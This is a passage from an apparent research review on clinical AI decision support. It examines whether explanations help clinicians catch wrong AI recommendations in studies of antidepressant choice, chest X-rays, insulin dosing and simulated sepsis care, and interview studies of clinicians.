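Adding features made almost no difference when the recommendation was right. Clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with features, the only combination that Jacobs and colleagues found significantly worse than no recommendation.

The wrong recommendation alone lowered the score to 0.298 (confidence interval 0.250 to 0.345). Adding features to the wrong recommendation lowered it further, to 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310). Only this further drop reflects the effect of the explanation, and the two intervals overlap heavily. Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the explanation types when the recommendation was wrong. The features did not bring the score back up, and they may have made it worse, but this comparison does not show that they did.

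We can roughly estimate how many clinicians switched to the recommended drug by assuming that the rest kept their own choice and that those who switched would otherwise have scored the average 0.357. The wrong drug scored 0, so about 17% must have switched to it without an explanation and 27% with a feature explanation. The right drug scored 1, and only about 6% switched to it, with or without a feature explanation. These percentages have wide margins of error, but they illustrate how an explanation could increase reliance on wrong advice without an offsetting increase in reliance on right advice.

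The vignettes gave clinicians the patient information they needed to catch the errors. For example, one wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient whose vignette mentioned hypertensive heart disease, and published guidelines advise against preferring the drug for such a patient. A list of four facts that favoured the prediction could draw attention away from the one fact that counted against the drug.

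The prescribing rules did slightly better (0.327 against 0.298), as one might expect if explanations work by letting clinicians verify an answer. Clinicians can check a recommendation against a rule about which drugs suit which patients. However, the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence.

The clinicians showed little sign of noticing the problem. Their average confidence in their own decision was 3.67 out of 5 when a wrong recommendation came with features, the same as when they had no recommendation. They rated these wrong recommendations 3.48 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly higher than they rated the other wrong ones, although that difference could also be due to chance.

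These results call for caution because clinicians disagreed with the expert panel most of the time even without AI (the baseline was 0.357), so some of the "errors" may reflect differences of opinion about antidepressants. The researchers also recruited online, partly through a Facebook page for medical education, and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. Still, participants prescribed these drugs in their own work, and each recommendation was labeled with a different model's name, so they could not learn during the experiment how much to trust the system.

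### When the explanation and the advice differ in quality

An explanation can be accurate even when the advice is wrong. For example, software might suggest pneumonia and correctly highlight a hazy area at the base of the left lung, when the cause is a partly collapsed lung. The explanation can also be the part that is wrong, as when the software correctly suggests pneumonia but highlights the wrong lung.

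Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, varied the correctness of the advice and the explanation separately. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice alone, advice with a heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time in every condition.

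Three radiologists had decided which suggestions were right, and had rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. This rating measures whether the explanation is true of the patient, which is different from whether it describes how the model reached its answer. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating and gave each combination a name:

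| | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer explanation | Revealing: the flaws help the reader spot the error | Confusing: the flaws put the reader off |
| Better explanation | Misleading: the reader accepts the error | Convincing: the reader accepts the right answer |

Averaged over all the images, the four conditions produced no significant difference in accuracy. The averages concealed opposite effects for right and wrong advice.

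Written explanations mostly made participants more willing to agree with the AI. Agreement was 67.3% with text, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. When the advice was wrong and the explanation was one of the better ones, text made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. When the advice was right and the explanation was poorer, this willingness to agree helped, and participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap.

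Heatmaps helped participants tell right advice from wrong only when the heatmap's quality correctly indicated whether the advice was right. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the heatmap was misleading or confusing. When the explanation was revealing or convincing, participants who had both a heatmap and text were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation. This is among the most favourable results for explanations in these experiments, and unlike several of the other effects, it remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

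Participants preferred the displays in nearly the opposite order. On average they ranked text first and heatmaps last, behind no explanation. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two made equally good suggestions. A hospital that chose its display based on clinicians' preferences would have picked text alone, which did worst when the advice was wrong.

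Whether explanations help on a ward therefore depends on how often errors come with poor explanations. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations for wrong advice generally contained much less correct information, which is encouraging. They chose their images to spread the ratings as evenly as possible, so misleading and confusing explanations may have been more common in the experiment than in practice. But they had three radiologists rate the explanations, while a doctor on a ward has to judge the quality alone. Participants spent no longer on poor explanations than on good ones, so they apparently did not investigate the flaws.

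In triage, an explanation that cites high lactate after a seizure would count as misleading, because the lactate value is correct but the risk score is too high.

### Shuffled explanations for insulin doses

An experiment on insulin dosing made the explanations wrong without changing the recommended doses. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. The method extends Shapley values to credit pairs of inputs as well as single ones, so it can show an effect that arises only when two findings occur together.

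Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first unaided, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses:

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the panel's dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The full system was significantly better than no AI, but adding the explanation to the AI's dose did not significantly improve accuracy. The clinicians also saw the same patients three times, with the conditions always in the same order. At least a week passed between rounds, but they may still have improved through practice.

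For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanations without warning the clinicians, but left the AI's doses unchanged. They shuffled the inputs and their contributions so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. For example, the display might have cited high blood sugar as a reason to give less insulin. The researchers asked experts to confirm that none of the shuffled explanations matched even a rare clinical situation.

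He and colleagues measured the effect with a benefit score that combines dose accuracy with the clinician's confidence. The system's benefit shrank when the explanations were shuffled, and in some cases reversed, most of all among junior doctors.

This shows that clinicians read the explanations and that nonsensical ones affected them. It does not show that explanations help clinicians catch errors, because the doses had not been altered. A clinician who moved away from a good dose because the explanation looked absurd made the same mistake as one who overrides a correct risk score because a bar in the explanation chart looks odd. Some of the lost benefit may also reflect lower confidence, which would be a sensible response to a nonsensical explanation. The benefit score does not separate lower confidence from moves away from good doses.

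This result differs from that of the Vienna experiment, where random charts had no detectable effect on how far physicians followed the advice. The insulin explanations listed real inputs with contributions that contradicted basic medical knowledge, so they may have been harder to ignore. But with only eight clinicians and ten cases, one or two people could account for much of the effect.

A different concern is that the genuine explanations had to follow rules based on specialists' objections to earlier versions. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had fallen from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this combination as a reason for a lower dose, while the revised method counted it as a reason for a higher one. Such rules raised the share of items that experts considered fully correct from 52.5% to 74.3%.

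But the rules change only the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model really had lowered the dose in response to that combination, the original explanation revealed a fault that the revised one hid. An explanation that has to agree with medical knowledge will look reasonable even when the model's reasoning isn't, so clinicians will see fewer of the strange reasons that could alert them to errors. It would be better to use the experts' objections to correct the model.

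### Who gains from explained advice

In the insulin study, junior doctors with one to three years of experience accounted for most of the improvement. Their doses became significantly more accurate when they used the system with explanations, while senior doctors mainly became more confident. The juniors had more room to improve, and the system gave them the kind of reasons a senior colleague might have offered.

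X-ray readers show a similar pattern. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine with 106 radiologists. The non-radiologists benefited from correct advice with explanations. The radiologists were already accurate on most of the cases, so they had little room to improve. The analysis covered only six cases, and participants knew that their answers would not affect real patients.

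These gains matter for triage because the doctor who answers a call at night is often junior. But clinicians who benefit from right advice because they cannot easily judge a case alone will also struggle to recognise wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of inexperienced readers far more than that of very experienced ones, and in the insulin study, the shuffled explanations harmed juniors most. Whether junior clinicians benefit overall depends on how often the system is right.

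Familiarity with AI did not solve this problem for the antidepressant prescribers. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, against 34% among those with no familiarity. Two-thirds of the recommendations were right, so this was probably too much scepticism, and accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose (a correlation of −0.19). The more familiar clinicians also rated the recommendations as more helpful, even though they used them less.

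Other favourable studies cannot show whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong predictions, because they included no wrong predictions. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked 121 telehealth providers to diagnose strep throat from a photograph and a list of symptoms. The providers judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four using an AI prediction. They were randomly assigned to see the prediction with figures for the system's accuracy, with similar past cases, or with bars for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue. These bars closely resemble the ones used with risk scores.

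The providers were more accurate with the AI than with the Centor score, but the AI was right about every patient, so a display that persuaded people to accept every prediction would have produced perfect results. No group saw the prediction alone, so the improvement could have come entirely from the prediction. The providers trusted the AI less than the Centor score and asked for more confirmatory tests. That caution may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because a system used in practice will sometimes be wrong.

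Studies that separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation tend to find that most of the effect comes from the prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose performance rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI, and to 88.5% with an explanation added. The paper reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. It finds that displays of which inputs or regions mattered, such as heatmaps, are more often linked to better opinions of the system, while their effect on decisions is less clear. Explanations that show similar cases or recognisable clinical concepts did better in several studies.

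Ud Din and colleagues treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, which would include the insulin study. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had many more clinicians and also randomised the explanations. None of these experiments involved triage, although a bedside simulation in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* comes closer, because it gave physicians safe and unsafe treatment recommendations for patients with sepsis.

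Unless otherwise noted, the table compares advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. Accuracy in the antidepressant study is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Explanation | Effect when the advice was right | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues) | Heatmap | 1.5 points more accurate with the standard model | 2.3 points more accurate with the biased model, not significant |
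| Choice of antidepressant (Jacobs and colleagues) | Four features of the patient's history | No real change (0.397 against 0.394) | Lower accuracy (0.262 against 0.298), not significant |
| Choice of antidepressant (Jacobs and colleagues) | Prescribing rules | No real change (0.390 against 0.394) | Higher accuracy (0.327 against 0.298), not significant |
| Findings on chest X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | Text | 6.6 points more accurate than with a heatmap when the explanation was poorer | 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap |
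| Findings on chest X-rays (Kayser and colleagues) | Heatmap and text | 5.7 points less accurate than with text alone when the explanation was poorer | 7.3 points more accurate than with text alone |
| Insulin dose (He and colleagues) | Genuine contributions of inputs and pairs of inputs | Doses 0.12 units closer to the panel's, not significant; right and wrong advice not separated | Not tested separately |
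| Insulin dose (He and colleagues) | Shuffled contributions | Benefit of the system reduced or reversed, with the AI's doses unaltered | Not tested separately |
| Strep throat (Gomez and colleagues) | Bars, similar cases or accuracy figures | More accurate than with the Centor score; no comparison with the AI alone | Not tested |

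## Simulated intensive care with safe and unsafe recommendations

In a simulated intensive care unit at Imperial College London, physicians stopped most of the dangerous drug doses that an AI system appeared to recommend. Every dose came with explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped physicians catch errors or led them to miss some.

### Advice about doses

The Imperial experiments concern sepsis treatment, not triage. Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors raise with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best dose of either for a particular patient. Too little treatment can lead to organ failure, but too much fluid can also damage the organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke.

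The research group had already built the AI Clinician, a system that recommends a dose of each drug. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients which doses tended to lead to survival in each group.

Errors are harder to define for a dose than for a risk score. A patient may survive a bad dose or die after a good one, so experts have to decide in advance which doses count as unsafe. Needless overrides also do less harm with doses than with risk labels. A clinician who overrides a safe dose uses their own, which may be just as safe, while overriding a correct "low risk" label leaves them with a wrong one.

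Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four kinds of hazardous treatment:

- no vasopressor and almost no fluid for a patient with very low blood pressure
- the maximum dose of vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure
- no fluid for a patient with low blood pressure who probably needs it
- the maximum dose of fluid for a patient who has probably had too much already

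In records from Boston hospitals, about 2.2% of doctors' decisions and about 2.0% of the AI Clinician's recommendations met one of these definitions. The first hazard was common among patients with average blood pressure below 55. Doctors gave them no vasopressor and little or no fluid 54% of the time, perhaps because some of them seemed well otherwise. So whether a decision is hazardous may depend on facts that the data do not include, even when the hazard seems obvious.

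### The on-screen experiment

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the group's first test of explanations, which was done on a computer screen. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients, the first four for practice. For each patient, the doctor saw the records alone, with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with the AI Clinician's recommendation, or with that recommendation and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

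The table shows how far doses differed, on average, from those of doctors who saw only the records. Vasopressor doses here and below are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

| Extra information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendation significantly changed what doctors prescribed, and adding an explanation had no further effect. These averages ignore direction, so a dose that moved away from the recommendation counts the same as one that moved towards it. The researchers also did not classify the recommendations as right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors caught errors.

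The explanation worked differently from SHAP. The AI Clinician recommends a dose for a whole group of similar patients, and the explanation listed the five inputs on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed why the patient belonged in the group but did not explain why the group should receive that dose.

This makes the list a poor tool for catching errors. Suppose a patient matches her group closely on temperature, sodium and three other inputs, but has much worse kidney function. Her kidney function is the best reason to doubt that the group's usual dose suits her, yet it would rank near the bottom and not appear on the list. Several doctors said the listed inputs did not seem physiologically plausible as reasons for the dose.

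Doctors in training rated the explanations 2.2 out of 5 for usefulness, and senior doctors rated them 2.0. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations.

The explanation had no added influence, possibly because the recommendation alone had already persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or because doctors got into the habit early of ignoring the list. They spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they probably did not study it closely. A better explanation might have had more effect.

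### The bedside simulation

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) moved the task to a simulated ward. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse and gave only scripted answers.

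For each patient, the physician chose doses for the next hour and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague or, if they were senior themselves, a second opinion. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician could revise their own doses and ask for help again. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if the system were about to carry it out automatically. Physicians could therefore disagree with a dose without judging it dangerous.

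The screen showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the system rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- how the system expected the dose to change the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced what the system had learned

Only the third is a feature explanation. The researchers wrote the recommendations and explanations themselves, without using a real AI system. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one. The researchers told physicians that the system had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients, which may have made them more cautious.

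Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, an earlier version of the paper, give the doses for every patient:

| Patient | Safe advice: fluid, vasopressor | Unsafe advice: fluid, vasopressor | Danger of the unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50, pneumonia | 900, 0 | 40, 0 | Leaves shock almost untreated |
| Woman of 84, urinary infection | 70, 0.09 | 5, 0.75 | Far too much vasopressor |
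| Woman of 42, COVID-19 and a new fever | 50, 0.04 | 100, 0.54 | Far too much vasopressor |
| Man of 63, perforated bowel | 236, 0.38 | 20, 0 | Stops a vasopressor he needs |
| Woman of 33, infected heart valves | 30, 0.02 | 278, 0.47 | Puts more fluid on her lungs |
| Man of 29, severe soft-tissue infection | 0, 0.19 | 377, 0.02 | Cuts vasopressor while shock worsens |

Most of the unsafe doses are extreme. For example, the woman with infected heart valves was receiving vasopressor at 0.04, and the unsafe advice would have given her nearly 12 times as much. None of the six unsafe recommendations meets the exact 2022 definition of a hazard, so the label depends on the researchers' clinical judgement. Doctors who tried the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to the companion paper *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe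 explainable AI*.

### Which recommendations physicians stopped

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). That is an error discrimination of 54 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points if the trials are treated as independent. Clinicians who judged AI advice in written primary care cases scored 33.5 points, but the errors in the two experiments may not have been equally easy to spot.

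Physicians stopped 44 safe recommendations, and some of those decisions may have been reasonable. The safe recommendation for the man with pneumonia was a large amount of fluid and no vasopressor, although his blood pressure was 78/42. The researchers accept in their notes that a doctor could reasonably start both treatments together.

In the abstract of the 2025 paper, Festor and colleagues report a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations, compared with 29% for safe ones. The 92% includes cases in which the physician asked for senior help instead of stopping the unsafe recommendation, because Festor and colleagues reason that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected it. This is plausible, but the senior colleague was hypothetical, and the 29% includes only safe recommendations that physicians stopped.

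The 63-point difference between the two figures is not a fair measure of error discrimination, because it counts requests for help only for unsafe recommendations. Physicians asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of them, depending on how often they did both. They stopped or escalated 92% of unsafe recommendations, which puts error discrimination between 27 and 56 points. Counting requests for help therefore improves discrimination only slightly at best, and may halve it.

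The paper's figures also cannot show what share of stops would be useful on a ward, because a third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe. If 2% were unsafe, roughly the AI Clinician's rate under the 2022 definitions, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000 and 284 of the 980 safe ones. Only about one stop in 18 would prevent a hazard. Once physicians learned that the system was usually safe, they would probably stop fewer recommendations of both kinds and might then miss more of the unsafe ones.

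Physicians could also refuse to let a machine deliver a dose and still be influenced by its advice. Their own vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A shift of 0.08 is twice the safe dose for the woman with COVID-19. In the clearest case, the woman with the urinary infection, the shift was not apparent among physicians who did not ask for help. The advice seems to have influenced mainly those who were unsure and wanted a colleague's opinion.

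Weight on advice, a measure of influence, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had measured only influence.

### Senior colleagues and the nurse

Physicians wanted senior help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. The share fell to 36% after safe advice, but that drop could be due to chance. Unsafe advice therefore made some physicians want a second opinion, which is useful if a senior colleague is available.

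Junior physicians, with less than five years of intensive care experience, asked for help much more often than seniors (70% of the time, compared with 28%). Juniors stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (These two rates cannot average to the overall 83%, but the discrepancy amounts to about one recommendation.) If requests for help are also counted, the rates are 94% for juniors and 91% for seniors. A junior who is alone at night and reluctant to wake a consultant may do worse than 94%.

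The researchers also tested whether a colleague could change a physician's mind. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse challenged the physician's decision three times. If the physician had decided to stop the recommendation, the nurse asked whether the AI hadn't seen thousands more patients than the physician had, what the point of new technology was if nobody used it, and how exposed the physician would be if the family learned about the decision to overrule the AI. If the physician had decided to allow the recommendation, the nurse used similar questions to argue against the AI.

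Two of the 38 physicians changed their minds. Both were junior, and both switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. With so few physicians, the true rate of changed decisions could be from about 1% to 18%.

The nurse did not persuade any physician to stop an unsafe recommendation they had accepted. If physicians accepted 17% of these recommendations, as they did overall, the nurse had only about six chances to change their minds. The nurse's script also gave no medical reason to reconsider. A real nurse might have pointed out that the patient's heart valves were leaking and that more fluid would end up in her lungs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well nurses catch errors in practice.

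### Where physicians looked

Physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, but the equipment worked for only 19 of the 38. Of those 19, 32% were senior, compared with 55% of all participants, so the gaze results mainly describe junior doctors. The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place, as a sign of attention.

The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. The companion paper attributes this difference almost entirely to the recommended dose. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, not a clear increase.

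Physicians also did not look at the patient's chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that physicians were trying to work out what was wrong with the recommendation. These physicians had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so one who had prescribed 0.04 had no need to consult the chart again when the recommendation was 0.47. Without that preparation, the lack of extra checking could be worrying, because the chart contains the facts needed to show that a dose is dangerous.

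Gaze patterns would be more informative if they differed between physicians who caught an unsafe recommendation and those who missed it. The researchers found no strong relationship between the number of fixations and how far the advice influenced a physician's dose. They do not report a separate comparison for the 13 unsafe recommendations that physicians failed to stop. Such a comparison would have included very few cases, because gaze data were available for only half the physicians.

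After the experiment, physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but gave the past cases only 1.4. Relative to its size on the screen, the panel of past cases drew the most gaze of the four explanations, about six times what chance would predict. It also contained the most text, so physicians may have looked at it longer because it took longer to read. Across the four explanations, usefulness ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations.

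### Whether the explanations helped

The companion paper argues that the results cast doubt on whether explanations protect against bad advice, because physicians rejected unsafe recommendations without paying clearly more attention to the explanations. The doubt is reasonable, but the experiment cannot show that the explanations failed.

All 38 physicians saw explanations with every recommendation. Without them, physicians might have stopped 70% of the unsafe doses or 95%, so we cannot tell from the 83% whether the explanations helped or did harm. A study with a comparison group would also need many more unsafe recommendations than the 76 in this simulation. If explanations raised the share that physicians stopped from 83% to 93%, the study would need about 160 unsafe recommendations with explanations and 160 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

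The explanations were also the same for safe and unsafe advice. The four explanations for the woman with infected heart valves did not change whether the recommended dose was 0.02 or 0.47. In a real system, the explanation would normally change with the recommendation, since a different dose should have a different predicted effect on survival. In this study, an explanation could reveal an error only if it conflicted with the recommended dose, for example by citing fluid on the lungs when the recommendation was to give more fluid. The researchers chose this design so that the quality of the explanation would not be another variable, and they acknowledge it as a limitation.

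The gaze comparison is too imprecise to show whether clinicians looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. Based on the published confidence intervals, and assuming the two sets of trials are independent, the true change in fixations on the explanations could be anything from a fall of about 4 to a rise of about 42. The upper figure is more than half of the 75 fixations recorded with safe advice. The researchers also calculated that their sample was too small to detect a difference.

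Measuring gaze precisely would still not show whether physicians used what they read. A physician may spot an absurd reason at a glance, or look at the panel for a long time only because it is confusing. Asking clinicians to think aloud as they weigh sepsis advice gives more direct evidence of their reasoning, although talking may change how they decide.

The unsafe doses were so extreme that physicians could recognise most of them from the numbers alone, which left little room for explanations to help. An explanation could help more when a dose is only somewhat too high, or when it looks normal but is dangerous because of one fact in the patient's history. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that defining unsafe doses this conservatively may have led physicians to stop a larger share of them than they would in practice.

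The simulation is good evidence that intensive care physicians who have already examined a patient and chosen a dose will stop most grossly unsafe recommendations. We should expect them to do worse at catching wrong risk scores. Experienced physicians know roughly how much vasopressor a patient needs, so they can spot a twelvefold increase in dose more easily than a falsely low risk score of 12%. The physicians in the simulation also had no competing patients and no deadline.

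The evidence about explanations is much weaker. The on-screen experiment compared advice with and without an explanation and found no added influence from one crude kind of feature list. The simulation adds only that physicians showed no obvious sign of turning to the explanations when the advice was dangerous.

The companion paper suggests a better design with six conditions, in which physicians would see safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor explanation or none. Comparing good and poor explanations would show whether physicians respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. For the results to be useful in triage, some of the unsafe advice would have to look plausible.

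## Interviews, think-aloud sessions and preference surveys

When clinicians explain why they would override a model, they mostly give sensible medical reasons, but many of those reasons would also lead them to reject correct predictions that surprised them. This evidence comes from interviews, surveys and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud while deciding. These methods can reveal reasoning, needs and misunderstandings that an override rate does not show, but the studies did not test participants on predictions known to be wrong, so they can't measure how often clinicians catch errors.

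### Thinking aloud about sepsis treatment

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues watched 24 US intensive care clinicians use a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, the dosing system from the Imperial experiments. Fifteen were attending physicians (senior doctors), three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions.

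Each clinician chose treatments for four real patients from past hospital records. The screen showed vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatments, with trend lines and abnormal values in red. The AI display changed from one patient to the next:

- no AI advice
- a recommendation for fluid and vasopressor, in words
- the recommendation with a SHAP chart of five inputs
- the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, which showed the model's score for each and how often past clinicians had chosen it

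Like the list in the Imperial on-screen experiment, the SHAP chart explained why the patient belonged to her group of similar patients, but not why that group should receive the treatment.

Nobody knows which treatments were right, so we can't tell whether any of the recommendations were wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues looked for moments when the model's recommendation differed from common practice. For two of the four patients, the model recommended more vasopressor, whereas most of the attending physicians who decided without AI gave more fluid and kept the vasopressor unchanged. For the other two, its recommendation matched the majority's choice. Each of these majorities comes from only about four physicians.

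Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, but their decisions hardly changed. They matched the model on both treatments about 42% of the time with every display, compared with 33% before seeing its advice. With 24 decisions per display, that is about ten matches against eight, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the study could have missed a substantial effect. The SHAP chart also always came after the plain text, so practice with the system may account for some of the chart's higher rating.

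The transcripts are more informative than these averages. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan for every patient |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
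| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The clinicians who ignored the advice were usually already confident in their own assessment. Some felt less sure after reading a recommendation they disagreed with, but kept to their plan. Those in the "consider" group deferred to the AI in three of their nine decisions, mainly when they were uncertain.

The negotiators accepted the advice on one treatment but not the other in 14 of 36 decisions. Others agreed with a recommendation but delayed part of it. For example, one physician would have given fluid first and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient had not responded. The equivalent in triage is a doctor who responds to a high score by asking the nurse to repeat the vital signs in an hour, rather than moving the patient to intensive care or dismissing the score. A study that counts only transfers would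 record this as an override, even though the score prompted a check that could catch the deterioration.

Negotiators also made the most use of the charts. One gave up a plan to restart a vasopressor because the treatment chart showed that very few past clinicians had done so. Another could not see from the SHAP chart why a low blood urea would favour fluid over a vasopressor, and rejected the AI's recommendation. But the chart explained only the patient's group, so the low urea was not the reason for the recommendation.

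Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that clinicians tended to trust or doubt the AI's advice to the same degree for every patient. If clinicians do the same on a ward, they will catch few errors without also rejecting good advice. Seniority did not explain the differences. Both members of the "trust" group were attending physicians.

### Correct alerts with poor explanations

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an Australian interview study by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, comes closest to examining whether clinicians reject a correct prediction because its explanation is poor. In 2024, the researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from intensive care about two patients whom a model had correctly identified as likely to deteriorate within eight hours. Each alert came with two explanations, produced by different methods and each listing three factors.

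For the first patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm as the top factor, while the other method did not include it among its three factors. For the second patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

These disagreements did not greatly worry the participants, as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient, and that they should weigh the explanation against everything else they knew. A senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was not very good, because staff would still have to find out what was happening to the patient.

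The condition that alerts be accurate is reasonable for a system as a whole, but a clinician cannot apply it to an individual patient, because nobody yet knows whether that patient's alert is accurate. A clinician who reviews every flagged patient regardless of the explanation will dismiss no correct alerts but will also follow up every false one. This works well when a review takes five minutes, but it does not help when staff use the score to decide who gets the last bed.

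Some participants were less tolerant. Seven wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of the patient, and three warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them. A junior doctor said that clinical teams can use scores to bargain with each other, because colleagues trust recorded data over someone's intuition. A doctor who doubts a score may therefore still follow it if overriding it means winning an argument.

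### What intensive care staff in Bristol wanted

For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) held two group interviews with four nurses and three resident doctors from an intensive care unit in Bristol. No consultants took part. The clinicians discussed two invented patients and their own decision-making, especially about discharge. They saw no model predictions.

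The main finding was that staff rely on a lot of information that a typical risk model does not include. They look at the patient from the end of the bed. A delirious patient may have good vital signs but need constant attention to stay safe. A nurse said the unit is slower to discharge someone who has already come back from the ward three or four times, even when the numbers look right. Staff also consider whether the receiving ward has enough nurses and whether specialists will be available at the weekend.

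The participants were confident they could handle bad advice. One doctor said the team would note a suggestion that did not match the patient's condition and "respectfully ignore it", as they already do with other information. We can't tell from this comment how often the team is right to override a suggestion.

The clinicians wanted short summaries with more detail a click away, and suggestions rather than instructions. One doctor would trust a system more if it listed the factors that supported a discharge than if it only called the patient fit to leave. Such a list is risky because it leaves out the evidence against discharge. Another doctor worried that if the system offered three options, staff might stop thinking of a fourth.

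### Which displays clinicians prefer

Several surveys asked clinicians to compare displays. In one, 206 clinicians recruited online judged three ways of showing how SHAP values changed over time for patients who might soon need intubation (insertion of a breathing tube).

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation. The first shows how much each input contributed to the score. The second, a counterfactual, shows what would have to change for the score to fall below a threshold. The third, a rule, gives a set of conditions that are enough to keep the score high. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) compared the same three types in interviews about heart failure. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) used a model that read admission notes,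 and compared two ways of highlighting words, examples of similar past patients, and reasons written by a language model.

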